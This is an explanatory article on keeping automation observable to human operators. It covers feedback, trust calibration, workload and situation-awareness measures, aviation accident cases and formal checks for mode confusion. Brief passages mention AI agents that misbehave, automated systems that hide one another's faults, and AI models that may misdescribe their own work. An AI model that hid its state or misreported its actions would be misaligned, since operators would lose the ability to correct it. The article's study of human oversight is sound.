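# Keeping powerful automation observable to its operators: feedback, trust and mental models

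## What operators need to see, and the terms used to describe it

Observability is how easily a person can tell from the available information what an automated system is doing and what it will do next. This sense of the term comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with equipment and how equipment can lead them into error. Much of the early work concerned the airliners of the 1980s, whose computers could fly most of a route. Researchers have since applied the same ideas to industrial plants, hospital equipment, military robots, partly automated cars and AI agents.

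In all these settings, a person remains responsible for the machine. This operator supervises it and must step in when it goes wrong. The operator depends on feedback, which here means any signal about the system's state, actions or intentions.

### From controlling to supervising

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the psychologist Norman (1989) blamed most of the trouble with automated systems on poor feedback rather than on automation itself. He used control theory to describe how the operator's job had changed. A controlled system has a desired state and some means of moving towards it. A feedback loop compares the actual state with the desired one to guide further correction. A pilot flying by hand is part of that loop. When the nose drops, the pilot pulls back, looks again and adjusts. An autopilot takes over the correcting and leaves the pilot to watch.

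This arrangement is usually called supervisory control. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes it as a cycle in which the person monitors the machine, receives feedback from it and tells it what to do next. How much there is to supervise depends on the machine's autonomy (how much it does without an instruction immediately beforehand) and its authority (what it may change or override).

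Supervising is less work than controlling, at least on a normal day. Newer airliners needed two crew members where older ones needed three. But controlling a process directly also gave operators information about it. Norman cites a study of paper mills, where operators once walked the floor and could smell, hear and feel the process. They later worked above it in a soundproof glass control room, where their meters did not give them the same knowledge of the mill.

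Supervisors of automation want to know much the same things. For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) spent three years studying Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots liked the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. Three questions from those cockpits became a shorthand for the problem of keeping automation observable: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?

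Woods and Sarter (1998) later extended the list in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. Some pilots asked how they had got into a particular mode. A mode is a configuration that determines how the system behaves and interprets the operator's inputs, so the same action can have different effects in different modes, and pilots who lose track of the mode make errors. Pilots also asked, "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" and complained that they knew there was some way to get the system to do what they wanted but could not find it.

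Researchers call it an automation surprise when the machine does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. Woods and Sarter report that crews usually discovered their misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through its target altitude without levelling off, and seldom from the displays.

### Observability, transparency and directability

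The displays in those cockpits did include data about the automation, so Woods and Sarter distinguished data availability from observability. Data availability means only that data is present somewhere in some form. Observability concerns the "cognitive work needed to extract meaning from available data", and it is higher when less work is needed.

A household water meter shows the difference. If a buried pipe leaks overnight, the householder could find out by comparing the meter readings at bedtime and breakfast. The data are available, but hardly anyone compares them, so the leak continues until the bill arrives. A phone alert saying that water has been running for eight hours uses the same meter and requires no calculation by the householder.

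Norman describes a similar case in aviation, in which an aircraft was losing fuel from one side and the autopilot kept it level by slowly turning the control wheel. The wheel was in plain view of three crew members, but neither pilot noticed its position until the flight engineer reported a puzzling fuel reading and left the cockpit to look at the wing.

On this definition, observability depends on the data, the observer and the situation together, so a newcomer on a busy flight may struggle to read a screen that an expert reads at a glance on a quiet one. Woods and Sarter propose a demanding test, which is that a good set of displays helps people notice more than they were looking for. They thought that the mode labels on the main flight display failed this test because pilots had to stare at them to catch a change, and that the moving map passed because it shows where the aircraft is and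 where it is heading in one picture. They wanted other displays to mark changes as they happen, show what should come next and when, and let pilots spot an abnormal pattern without reading each item.

Woods has since made the same demand of AI agents. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) describes "What's Next" diagrams, which show what each agent in a group will do next given everything else going on. Woods adds that only custom examples exist so far, with no tools that scale. When some automated systems monitor others, the person supervising them needs to be able to observe both layers.

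Transparency is a property of the design, namely how much the system discloses about its goals, reasoning and expected outcomes. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines it as an interface's capacity to help an operator understand a machine's intent, reasoning, performance and plans. Bhaskara instead defines transparency as the operator's awareness of these things, which makes it a property of the operator rather than the design, and some of the work that Chen and colleagues cite counts observability as one part of transparency. It is better to keep transparency and observability distinct. A design that disclosed every step of a machine's reasoning in a log of ten thousand lines would be very transparent, but an operator with thirty seconds to act would get almost nothing from it.

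Observability alone gives the operator no influence over the machine. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, therefore pair it with directability, the ability to redirect the machine's activities fluently when the operator sees a need. An off switch is a poor substitute because, as Woods and Sarter point out, it leaves only two choices. Either the machine does the whole job without the benefit of what the operator knows, or the operator takes over the whole job without the machine's help, often in the middle of a deteriorating situation. Operators need intermediate options, such as controlling one part of a problem in detail or making a general correction to the plan.

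### Mental models and trust

Operators predict what a machine will do using a mental model, a working picture of how it behaves. Norman argued that people build this picture entirely from what he called the system image, which is the information available to them from the system, its surroundings and the instructions they receive. The designer's knowledge of the machine therefore reaches operators only if it appears in one of those three places.

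Norman added that after the operator gives a command, only feedback can update the operator's mental model. A wrong model can therefore last a long time if nothing on the displays contradicts it. Instruction does not necessarily make up for missing feedback. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught pilots a set of basic modes and left them to learn the rest on the job, so pilots learned the hardest parts last and with the least help.

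No operator fully understands a complex system, and trust substitutes for some of the missing understanding. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust a system but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. Recording only how often people accept a machine's advice therefore does not measure their trust.

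Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities and leads to misuse, which is relying on automation when it is wrong. Distrust falls short of those capabilities and leads to disuse, which is rejecting automation when it is right. Chen and colleagues classify an operator's decisions as follows.

| The automation is | The operator | Outcome |
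|---|---|---|
| right | accepts its suggestion | proper use |
| right | overrides it or adjusts it wrongly | disuse |
| wrong | overrides it and corrects it | proper disuse |
| wrong | accepts its suggestion | misuse |
| wrong | overrides it with another mistake | error |

Calibrated trust does not guarantee a good result, because an operator who rightly doubts a plan can still replace it with a bad one. Trust should also be specific. A driver might reasonably trust a car's lane-keeping on a dry motorway but not in snow, so a single level of trust would be wrong in one of those conditions.

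Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. Chen and colleagues illustrate these with an unmanned ground vehicle. Its purpose might be to detect threats along a route. Information about process would include whether it only watches an area or identifies threats within a certain distance, and information about performance would include the kinds of terrain on which it does badly.

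According to Lee and See, trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile, although much of the evidence they cite comes from studies of trust between people. They also warn against equating a trusting disposition with misuse. In one experiment they describe, when an automated system's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

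Chen and colleagues state explicitly that designers should not expect greater transparency to raise trust. An operator who learns more about an unreliable system ought to trust it less.

### Measuring situation awareness and workload

Nobody can read observability off a screen in standard units. Experimenters instead measure its likely effects on the operator, chiefly situation awareness and workload.

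In human factors researcher Mica Endsley's 1995 theory, situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. Bhaskara gives the example of a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft, works out what they are probably trying to do from their spacing and location, and judges how likely they are to attack.

The best-known measure is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation and asks participants about the situation while they cannot see the displays. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants in a flight simulator answered 38 questions over six freezes, turning to one side so they could not see the instruments. Their score was the number of correct answers.

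*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, cites an analysis in which SAGAT detected the expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies. It did so in 94% of the 64 studies that used the technique as intended. These percentages are encouraging, but they measure how often results matched researchers' predictions, so they support the method only as far as those predictions were correct.

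Experimenters cannot freeze the task on a real road to question the operator. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* describes an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, in which the experimenter asks questions while the task continues. Eye tracking is another option. Inferring awareness from good performance is riskier, because an operator can do well without knowing what is going on.

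Workload is the mental demand a task places on the operator. *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* lists the usual ways of measuring it: performance on the main task, performance on a second task done alongside it, physiological signals from the brain, heart or eyes, and the operator's own ratings.

Ratings are the most common measure of workload, and the standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, the person's own performance, effort and frustration. The raw score is the average of the six ratings. For the weighted score, the person compares all fifteen pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that mattered more. The experimenter multiplies each rating by the number of times the person picked that scale, adds up the products and divides by 15. *Understanding Workers'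 Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, a review of 46 studies of people working with collaborative robots, found that more than half used the questionnaire and five used eye tracking.

*MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviewed 19 articles that used a standard multitasking test. The mean rating was 25.3 on easy versions and 62.8 on hard ones, so questionnaire scores clearly rise with difficulty. But scores ranged from 10 to 56 on the easy versions and from 45 to 77 on the hard ones, so a score of 50 could have come from either. It is therefore much safer to compare scores within one experiment than across several.

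Woods and Sarter observe that a clumsy interface tends to burden operators when they are already busiest. A single workload rating at the end of a session can also hide such a peak by averaging over the whole session. Continuous recording helps. *Multimodal workload assessment during simulator-based instrument flight training* combined ratings after the flight with heart rate tracked throughout by a chest strap.

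### The three levels of the SAT model

Many transparency experiments base their designs on Chen and colleagues' Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which specifies what an interface should disclose about an intelligent machine. The model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and draws on the three bases of trust.

Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Chen and colleagues describe a control station for unmanned vehicles that draws each possible route as a dashed line on a map. The line becomes solid once the operator confirms the plan.

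Level 2 adds the reasoning behind a proposal, including the constraints and trade-offs. In one suggested display, the size of a vehicle's icon represents how soon it could reach the target, and the icon's opacity represents how well its equipment suits the mission. An operator can then see at a glance that the software passed over the closest vehicle because that vehicle could not do the job, even though it would arrive first.

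Level 3 covers projected outcomes, the chance of success and the uncertainty around both. Bhaskara describes a robot's display that used red blocks to predict how much of its resources an action would consume. One solid block meant low consumption. A solid block beside a half-transparent one meant consumption would be at least low and possibly moderate.

These levels correspond closely to Wiener's three questions of what, why and what next. They do not cover the pilots' later question about how to stop the machine, so a system could satisfy all three and still be hard to redirect. Chen and colleagues note that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result, not the level that explains the reasoning. They also expect each addition to give the operator more to read, and suggest that software could offset some of this work by calculating the projections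 itself and combining the information in a single display.

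## The argument that more capable automation needs more feedback

The argument that more capable automation needs more feedback draws heavily on Norman's 1989 paper. Norman thought the cause of industrial accidents was automation of intermediate intelligence, not too much automation, as many people believed at the time. This automation was powerful enough to take over work that people used to do, but it could not handle every abnormality and did not keep people informed as a human colleague would. When it could no longer cope, the operator had to take over without knowing the state of the system. Norman drew his three cases from aviation, which he considered the best-documented industry.

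### Three cases from the cockpit

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. The autopilot countered this by turning the control wheel to the left, until it could turn the wheel no further. The aircraft then rolled over and dived 31,500 feet before the captain regained control. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries.

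The *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows that the captain knew about the engine problem and that the flight engineer was trying to restart the engine. They did not know how close the aircraft was to going out of control. Norman is therefore only partly right to describe the crew as unaware of the developing problem.

| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft |
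|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | centred | wings level |
| 10:12:30 | about 7° left | about 2° left bank |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left bank |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left bank |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | wings level, rolling right |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right bank |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left; captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right bank |

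For more than two and a half minutes, the aircraft's attitude looked almost normal while the autopilot made larger and larger corrections to keep it that way. The position of the wheel was the best sign that the situation was getting worse, but the captain did not have his hands on the wheel and did not regularly check it.

The last minute fits Norman's account less well. After the autopilot reached its limit, 67 seconds passed before the captain disconnected it. For most of that time, the attitude indicator, right beside the airspeed indicator he was watching, showed a growing bank. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The procedure in his training manual was to correct for a failed engine with the rudder, which this autopilot could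 not move, and then disengage the autopilot. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, and those crews had no such trouble. A silent autopilot was therefore not enough to cause the accident, though the NTSB did conclude that it "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

Norman's second case involved no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, and the captain died. The first officer had called out that the approach was too low and got no answer. He did not find this odd, because the captain often flew low and hardly ever answered callouts. The captain was also the president of the airline and had just hired him. The captain was incapacitated, and may already have died of a heart attack. Norman also cites a simulator study by United Airlines in which captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach. A quarter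 of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it. Norman concluded that people can lose track of a situation even without automation if whoever is in control gives them no feedback.

Norman's third case was the fuel leak described earlier. The flight engineer reported a puzzling fall in the level of tank 3 while all three engines were drawing fuel from tank 2. By the time the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and it began to roll. Norman later took part in an informal re-run of the incident in a Boeing 727 simulator. The flight engineer again missed the position of the wheel, even though he had read the original incident report.

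### The autopilot and the first officer

Norman then proposed a thought experiment. A captain hands control to the autopilot on one flight and to the first officer on another. From the captain's point of view, both flights are automated, since the captain is not flying either one. If a fault slowly develops, the autopilot will compensate and the captain will find out only by chance. A first officer flying by hand would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and wonder aloud why. The remark would be useful even if neither pilot knew the cause. In the fuel leak, the flight engineer's comment was enough to start the search, although he did not know what was wrong.

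The comparison depends on a talkative crew, and the Cape Cod crash shows that human crews can be as uninformative as an autopilot. Who is flying also matters. On the China Airlines flight, neither pilot was making the corrections, so neither could feel them growing. The first officer did tell the captain that the speed was falling, and later that the aircraft was banking right, but by then the captain was already disconnecting the autopilot.

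The NTSB likewise thought that the captain would probably have been more alert to the problem if he had been flying by hand. But its reasoning points to a different remedy, having the pilot resume manual control as soon as something fails. Norman wanted the autopilot to report its own effort so that the pilot could keep using it. He planned a formal experiment to compare the two flights, but the paper compares them only by argument.

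He blamed the lack of feedback partly on designers' insensitivity to operators' needs, but also saw an innocent reason, which is that the automation itself does not need the feedback. A device built to keep an aircraft level does so equally well whether or not anybody knows how hard it is working, and once it does, its designer has finished the job. Feedback becomes necessary only when something fails or the device meets a situation it cannot handle, and those cases are easy to leave out of a design brief.

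Adding useful feedback is also difficult. An autopilot that reports when it is compensating more than usual would need a second process to watch its ordinary feedback loop, and some standard for what is usual. Norman thought any competent programmer could write this for a particular case, such as an unusual control wheel position. The difficulty was detecting anomalies in other systems that nobody had anticipated. Software would need a working representation of the fuel system, and of what each control setting implies, to recognise that tank 3 should not be emptying while the engines draw from tank 2. It would then have to point out the problem as naturally as a colleague would. Nobody knew how to build that in 1989. AI models can now hold the conversation, but that does not mean they describe their own work accurately.

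### Silent compensation in numbers

Silent compensation is when automation corrects a growing fault without alerting anyone, until it reaches the limit of what it can correct. Norman made the idea well known in aviation, but Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already described it in the process industries. She wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes that would otherwise reveal a trend.

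Without feedback, a crew can lose the time it needs to respond to a fault. Suppose an autopilot can correct an imbalance of up to 10 units, and a fault grows by 0.5 units a minute. The autopilot fully offsets the fault for 20 minutes, keeping the aircraft straight and level, then reaches its limit and the aircraft starts to go out of control. If the autopilot gives no warning, the crew learns of the fault only at minute 20. If it alerts the crew when its correction reaches 4 units, the crew learns of the fault at minute 8 and has 12 minutes to find the cause.

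The warning time is (L − R) / r, where L is the limit of the autopilot's correction, R is the level at which it reports, and r is the rate at which the fault grows. The rows below show how the autopilot's authority affects the warning time when R is 4 units.

| Limit of correction | Growth of fault per minute | Control lost | Warning time with a report | Imbalance at takeover without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
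| 5 units | 0.5 units | minute 10 | 2 minutes | 5 units |
| 10 units | 0.5 units | minute 20 | 12 minutes | 10 units |
| 20 units | 0.5 units | minute 40 | 32 minutes | 20 units |
| 10 units | 2 units | minute 5 | 3 minutes | 10 units |

Doubling the autopilot's authority from 10 to 20 units gives a crew that gets a report 32 minutes of warning instead of 12. A crew that gets no report still has no warning, and its emergency is worse because it has to handle an imbalance twice as large. This is the main reason to think that feedback matters more as automation gains authority. Even without feedback, though, extra authority can make emergencies rarer. If the fault stopped growing at 15 units, the stronger autopilot could contain it indefinitely, while the weaker one would lose control.

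The last row shows a weakness of fixed thresholds. If a crew needs five minutes to diagnose a fault and act, a report at 4 units is early enough for a slow fault but too late for a fast one. Showing how quickly the correction is growing, or roughly how long remains before the limit, would help. Real faults also do not grow steadily. On the China Airlines flight, the wheel went from about 7° to about 20° in half a minute. A report at 15° would have come between half a minute and a minute before the autopilot reached its limit, and perhaps two minutes before the captain disconnected it. That might well have been enough time, but only if the captain had acted at once.

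Woods and Sarter call the end of such a sequence a bumpy transfer of control. The crew takes over late and unprepared, and the aircraft swings about while they work out how to correct it. US regulators now address both the disturbance and the lack of warning. Federal regulations (eCFR) allow no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path when an automatic control function disengages in normal conditions. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) calls for an alert about conditions that could make manual flying exceptionally hard after the autopilot disengages, such as an aircraft that is significantly out of trim and so will not hold steady unless the pilot keeps pushing on the controls.

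Slow changes are also hard to detect when the autopilot causes them. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1992) describes three Boeing 747s that rolled gradually while cruising on autopilot. One was a cargo flight over Canada at night in December 1991. Its crew first noticed a problem when navigation system warning lights came on, and by then the aircraft had banked past 90 degrees. It lost about 10,000 feet. The other two reached banks of about 71 and 52 degrees. Certification guidance at the time allowed three seconds between the aircraft's response to a malfunction and the pilot's correction. That is reasonable for a sudden lurch, but a roll too slow to feel may give the pilot nothing to react to. Among other things, the NTSB asked for audible and visual warnings of excessive bank angles. Such warnings would catch this failure, but only once the aircraft was already in an abnormal position.

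### From autopilots to automation in general

Norman's cases concern automation that reaches the limit of what it can compensate for. Woods and Sarter broadened the claim in 1998, and later researchers usually have their version in mind. They argued that as machines gain more autonomy, authority and complexity, their observability has to increase to match, or automation surprises follow.

They based this on their own simulator studies and on pilot surveys, incident reports and accident investigations. Surprises are most likely, they found, when three conditions coincide:

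- The system acts without an immediately preceding instruction from the operator.
- The operator's mental model of how the system behaves in different situations has gaps.
- The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next, relative to what is happening in the world.

Each condition makes the others worse. An autopilot that changes mode only on command is fairly easy to follow even with poor displays, because the pilot knows that a command has been entered. Once it can change mode by itself, the pilot has to predict the change from a mental model or see it on a display. If the mental model doesn't cover that change and the display is poor, the pilot can detect it only from the aircraft's behaviour. Complexity adds to the problem because pilots have to learn each new mode, and airlines were under pressure to shorten training as they bought more complicated aircraft.

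Woods and Sarter add what they call the escalation principle, which is that people must process more information to cope as trouble in the underlying process grows or events speed up. They have to monitor more, communicate more and decide more quickly where to look. A clumsy interface therefore burdens operators most when they are already busy. A pilot on a quiet cruise can take a minute to work out what mode the autopilot is in, but may not have that minute during an approach with a failing engine.

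This principle supports making feedback better rather than simply adding more of it. Operators have a greater need to know what the machine is doing in an emergency, but every additional message also gives them more to read.

When several automated systems work together, one can hide the faults of another. Woods summarises a 2025 re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some of them, one automated system compensated for another's misbehaviour and so put the aircraft into an unusual state that was even harder to recover from. Norman's proposed monitor would have to track these interactions as well as how hard a single autopilot is working.

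Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, restate the argument for systems with high autonomy and authority. "Strong" refers to authority and "silent" to low observability. "Wrong" refers to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning that a machine cannot determine whether its model of the world matches the actual world. Such a literal-minded machine acts correctly for the situation in its model, but the same action may be disastrous in the actual one. Dekker and Woods consider some mismatches inevitable, so someone must notice when the machine misbehaves and redirect it. This is difficult if its behaviour is opaque and its controls are clumsy.

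This goes beyond Norman's cases. The autopilots he described were responding to a real imbalance, and the trouble was that they did so quietly and could correct it only up to a limit. A literal-minded system can act forcefully on a false reading while still far from the limit of its authority, as the flight-control software did in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A report that the system was nearing that limit might therefore come too late or never come. The operator would need to see which reading the system was acting on and have another source to check it against.

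All of these arguments draw heavily on failures, which are good evidence of how things go wrong but don't show how often silent automation works well. Norman noted that accident rates had fallen as automation spread through the airlines. Woods and Sarter reported that most breakdowns between crews and automation had no significant consequences, which they credited to pilots' skill at working around the machine. The claim that more capable automation needs more feedback concerns the accidents that remain, so it is compatible with automation having made flying much safer overall.

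### More intelligence or less

Norman allowed one large exception, for equipment that never fails and can handle every possible situation. Such equipment would need no operator, and so no feedback. The need for feedback therefore cannot keep rising with capability. It depends on how much a person may still have to do, how suddenly, and what is at stake. If a system can handle all but one situation in a million, its operator will rarely have to step in, but may then face a situation unlike any they have seen.

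In practice this exception may not matter much. Dekker and Woods maintain that fundamental research has found hard limits to how robust a system with high autonomy and authority can be. Norman also treated perfect automation as hypothetical, and advised designers to expect unexpected events. But a designer could reasonably reply that money spent on feedback might prevent more harm if spent on reliability, especially where operators seldom manage to recover from failures, and Norman's argument does not settle that trade-off.

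Norman proposed making automation either more intelligent or less. He wanted more of the intelligence to go into reporting, and if that was not possible, he was willing to remove some of the automation. This is compatible with Woods and Sarter's view that added capability is the source of the difficulty, provided the ability to act is distinguished from the ability to report. Giving an autopilot more authority leaves its crew less able to handle a failure if its reporting stays the same, but more able to handle one if its reporting improves too.

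Woods and Sarter also suggested reducing the number of modes. Airlines used different modes and disagreed about which were basic enough to teach, yet every mode was available on every flight, including those the crew had never learned. Modes with the same purpose also had different names on different aircraft. They thought it would be most valuable to simplify the rules by which one mode leads to another, because mode changes that pilots did not directly command were a major source of breakdowns. Simpler automation needs less explanation, but simplifying it requires agreement among manufacturers, airlines and regulators that compete or have different priorities.

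Limiting the machine's authority is another option, but a limit is far more useful if the operator can see the automation approaching it. In the worked example, lowering the limit from 10 units to 5 means that the crew takes over a smaller imbalance, but does so sooner and more often. The China Airlines accident suggests that a limit is not much protection by itself. The autopilot could turn the wheel only 22.9° and had no control over the rudder, while the recorder later showed wheel deflections of more than 50°. The captain therefore had plenty of control in reserve when the autopilot reached its limit, but he had no indication that it had done so.

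### Bainbridge's ironies

Norman, like Woods and Sarter, mostly asks what the machine should tell the operator, while Bainbridge asked whether the operator would still be able to use that information. She observed that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest part of the job.

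One difficulty is that manual control skills fade without use. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and sets it oscillating. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may therefore perform like a novice when taking over. Operators usually take over because something is wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the first generation of operators to monitor automatic systems were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors would never acquire.

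An operator taking over also needs to know the current situation. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over at once cannot do that and must make decisions with very little information. In the worked example, a report at 4 units gives the crew 12 minutes, which may be less than some of those operators took before an ordinary shift.

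People may also be unable to do the monitoring. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance as showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching something for more than about half an hour when little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, which raises the question of who will notice if the alarm stops working. Alert operators can also make mistakes. The China Airlines captain was awake and busy but looking at the wrong instrument, and the NTSB did not find that boredom or fatigue explained his actions.

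Bainbridge's most serious objection is that monitoring a computer that makes decisions is an impossible task for a human operator. If the computer decides faster than the operator can, using more information and more exact criteria, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to assess its decisions.

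The objection grows stronger as machines become more capable, and better displays alone do not answer it. Bainbridge proposed changing the machine. If a person must check its decisions in detail, it should reach them by a method and at a pace that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. She also thought automatic systems should fail obviously, because a gradual decline in performance, which engineers often consider a virtue, is harder for the person monitoring the system to detect. She saw no useful role for the operator in failures that develop within seconds. Such systems need a reliable automatic response, and if that is not possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the system should not be built.

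Bainbridge wondered whether displays could be too good. People remember information better when they have had to think about what it means, so an operator whose display makes everything obvious might learn little about how the process works, and struggle when the display fails or does not fit the situation. She offered this as speculation, and it may apply only to some tasks, but it suggests that the display that helps operators most today may not keep them competent for ten years. She recommended that operators maintain their skills through regular practice, either with a short period of manual control in each shift or on a simulator. The most successful automation may therefore require the most spending on training, because operators rarely have to intervene.

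### More feedback or better feedback

Norman wanted feedback that was continuous but unobtrusive and suited to the situation, not simply more data or more alarms. In all three of his cases the data were available, but he complained that nobody and nothing drew attention to them. He thought that adding alarms, each with a single threshold, was a good example of how not to inform people. He admitted that existing attempts at the feedback he wanted tended to irritate people as much as they informed them.

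Woods and Sarter make the same point about piecemeal fixes. If designers add an indicator after each incident, the cockpit fills with symbols and sounds, and the crew finds it harder to pick out what matters. For automation that compensates silently, they wanted feedback that grew stronger in stages as the automation neared the limit of its authority, or when two systems were competing for control of the same surface. A tone that sounded whenever the automation was active would be less useful, even though it would provide more feedback. They thought prototypes and trials with crews would be needed to settle when such a signal should appear and how noticeable it should be.

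The claim is therefore better read as one about observability, as Woods and Sarter phrased it. That reading is more plausible, but it is nearly true by definition, since operators who cannot easily tell what a machine is doing will be surprised more often. To be testable, the claim must predict that a particular change to a display will help operators detect problems sooner, and that the change will matter more as the machine gains authority. Testing the second prediction requires an experiment that varies both the machine's authority and the quality of its feedback, since varying the display alone can show only that good displays help.

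## Formal analysis: when a display tells too little to predict the machine

A designer can check whether a display shows enough for an operator who notices everything to predict what the machine will do, before asking whether operators will notice what it shows. Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, developed a mathematical way to check this around 2000. Their test considers what information the operator gets and when, and ignores its colour, size and position. It is therefore a demanding test of data availability rather than observability. If a display fails, neither better graphics nor a more attentive operator can make up for the missing information.

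### Running the machine and the operator's model together

Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, describe the machine as a set of states with transitions between them. The operator triggers some transitions, and others happen automatically. This description suits autopilots well. In *Pilot autopilot interaction*, they note that logical statements make up more than 80 percent of the code in modern automatic flight control systems, and continuous equations make up the rest.

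The analyst then specifies the task, the display and the user model. The task is a list of the states, or groups of states, that the operator has to tell apart. The display reports some of the machine's events, groups others under one label, and hides the rest. The user model is what the operator knows about the machine from the display, the manual and training. It is also a set of states and transitions, usually much smaller than the machine's, and it changes state only when the operator acts or the display reports something.

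The analyst runs the machine and the user model side by side through every possible sequence of events, looking for three kinds of fault:

- In an error state, the user model indicates one mode and the machine is in another.
- In a blocking state, the machine can do something that the user model does not include.
- In an augmenting state, the user model includes an action that the machine will not carry out.

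One example is a simplified autopilot with a capture function, which levels the aircraft off at an altitude the pilot has chosen. The function works only when armed. The pilot arms it with a button, but the autopilot can disarm it without signaling the change.

| State of the autopilot | Display | What happens at the chosen altitude |
|---|---|---|
| climbing, capture armed | CLIMB | the aircraft levels off and the display changes to HOLD |
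| climbing, capture not armed | CLIMB | the aircraft keeps climbing |
| holding altitude | HOLD | the aircraft stays there |

The pilot's task is to know whether the aircraft will level off. Suppose the pilot thinks that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft arrives. One possible sequence of events goes like this:

| Event | Autopilot | Display | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | climbing, not armed | CLIMB | will not level off |
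| pilot presses the button | climbing, armed | CLIMB | will level off |
| autopilot disarms capture | climbing, not armed | CLIMB | will level off |
| aircraft reaches the altitude | climbing, not armed | CLIMB | holding altitude |

The pilot's mental model becomes wrong at the third event, and the pilot cannot find out until the fourth. Assuming that capture had disarmed would not help, because the pilot would then be wrong on every flight where it had not. The pilot's actions and the display are identical in both cases, so no amount of training can teach the pilot to tell them apart. An ARMED label that goes out when capture disarms would show the difference immediately.

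The fault arises because the autopilot can disarm capture by itself. If only the button could disarm it, a pilot with a perfect memory would not need the label. This is a precise version of Woods and Sarter's point that surprises are most likely when a machine acts without having just received an instruction.

The other two faults can appear in the same autopilot. If the pilot's model did not include levelling off, the change to HOLD would produce a blocking state. If the pilot thought the button worked while the aircraft was holding altitude, but the autopilot ignored it, that would be an augmenting state.

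Degani and Heymann described an autopilot, in use at the time, whose display made it impossible for pilots to predict its behaviour. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, found a similar problem in the 737 MAX's trim system, which moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Pulling back on the control column stopped the trim motor if the autopilot was trimming the nose down by mistake, but not if the flight-control software known as MCAS was doing it. The designers could predict what pulling back would do, but a pilot who did not know which system was active could not. Barshi and colleagues suggest that a prominent mode label, an alert or training could have solved this problem. However, they did the analysis after both crashes, when they knew which part of the aircraft to model, so it shows that the method can describe the fault but not that an analyst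 would have picked out that part in time.

### The MD-88 that did not level off

The best-studied case comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer of NASA described five altitude deviations from these flights. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) retells the one known as "kill the capture".

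The crew had permission to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet, which armed the capture function, and set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched to a mode that climbs at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to begin levelling off. The autopilot entered a mode for this manoeuvre, called altitude capture, and disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned a wheel to set a climb rate of about 4,000 feet a minute.

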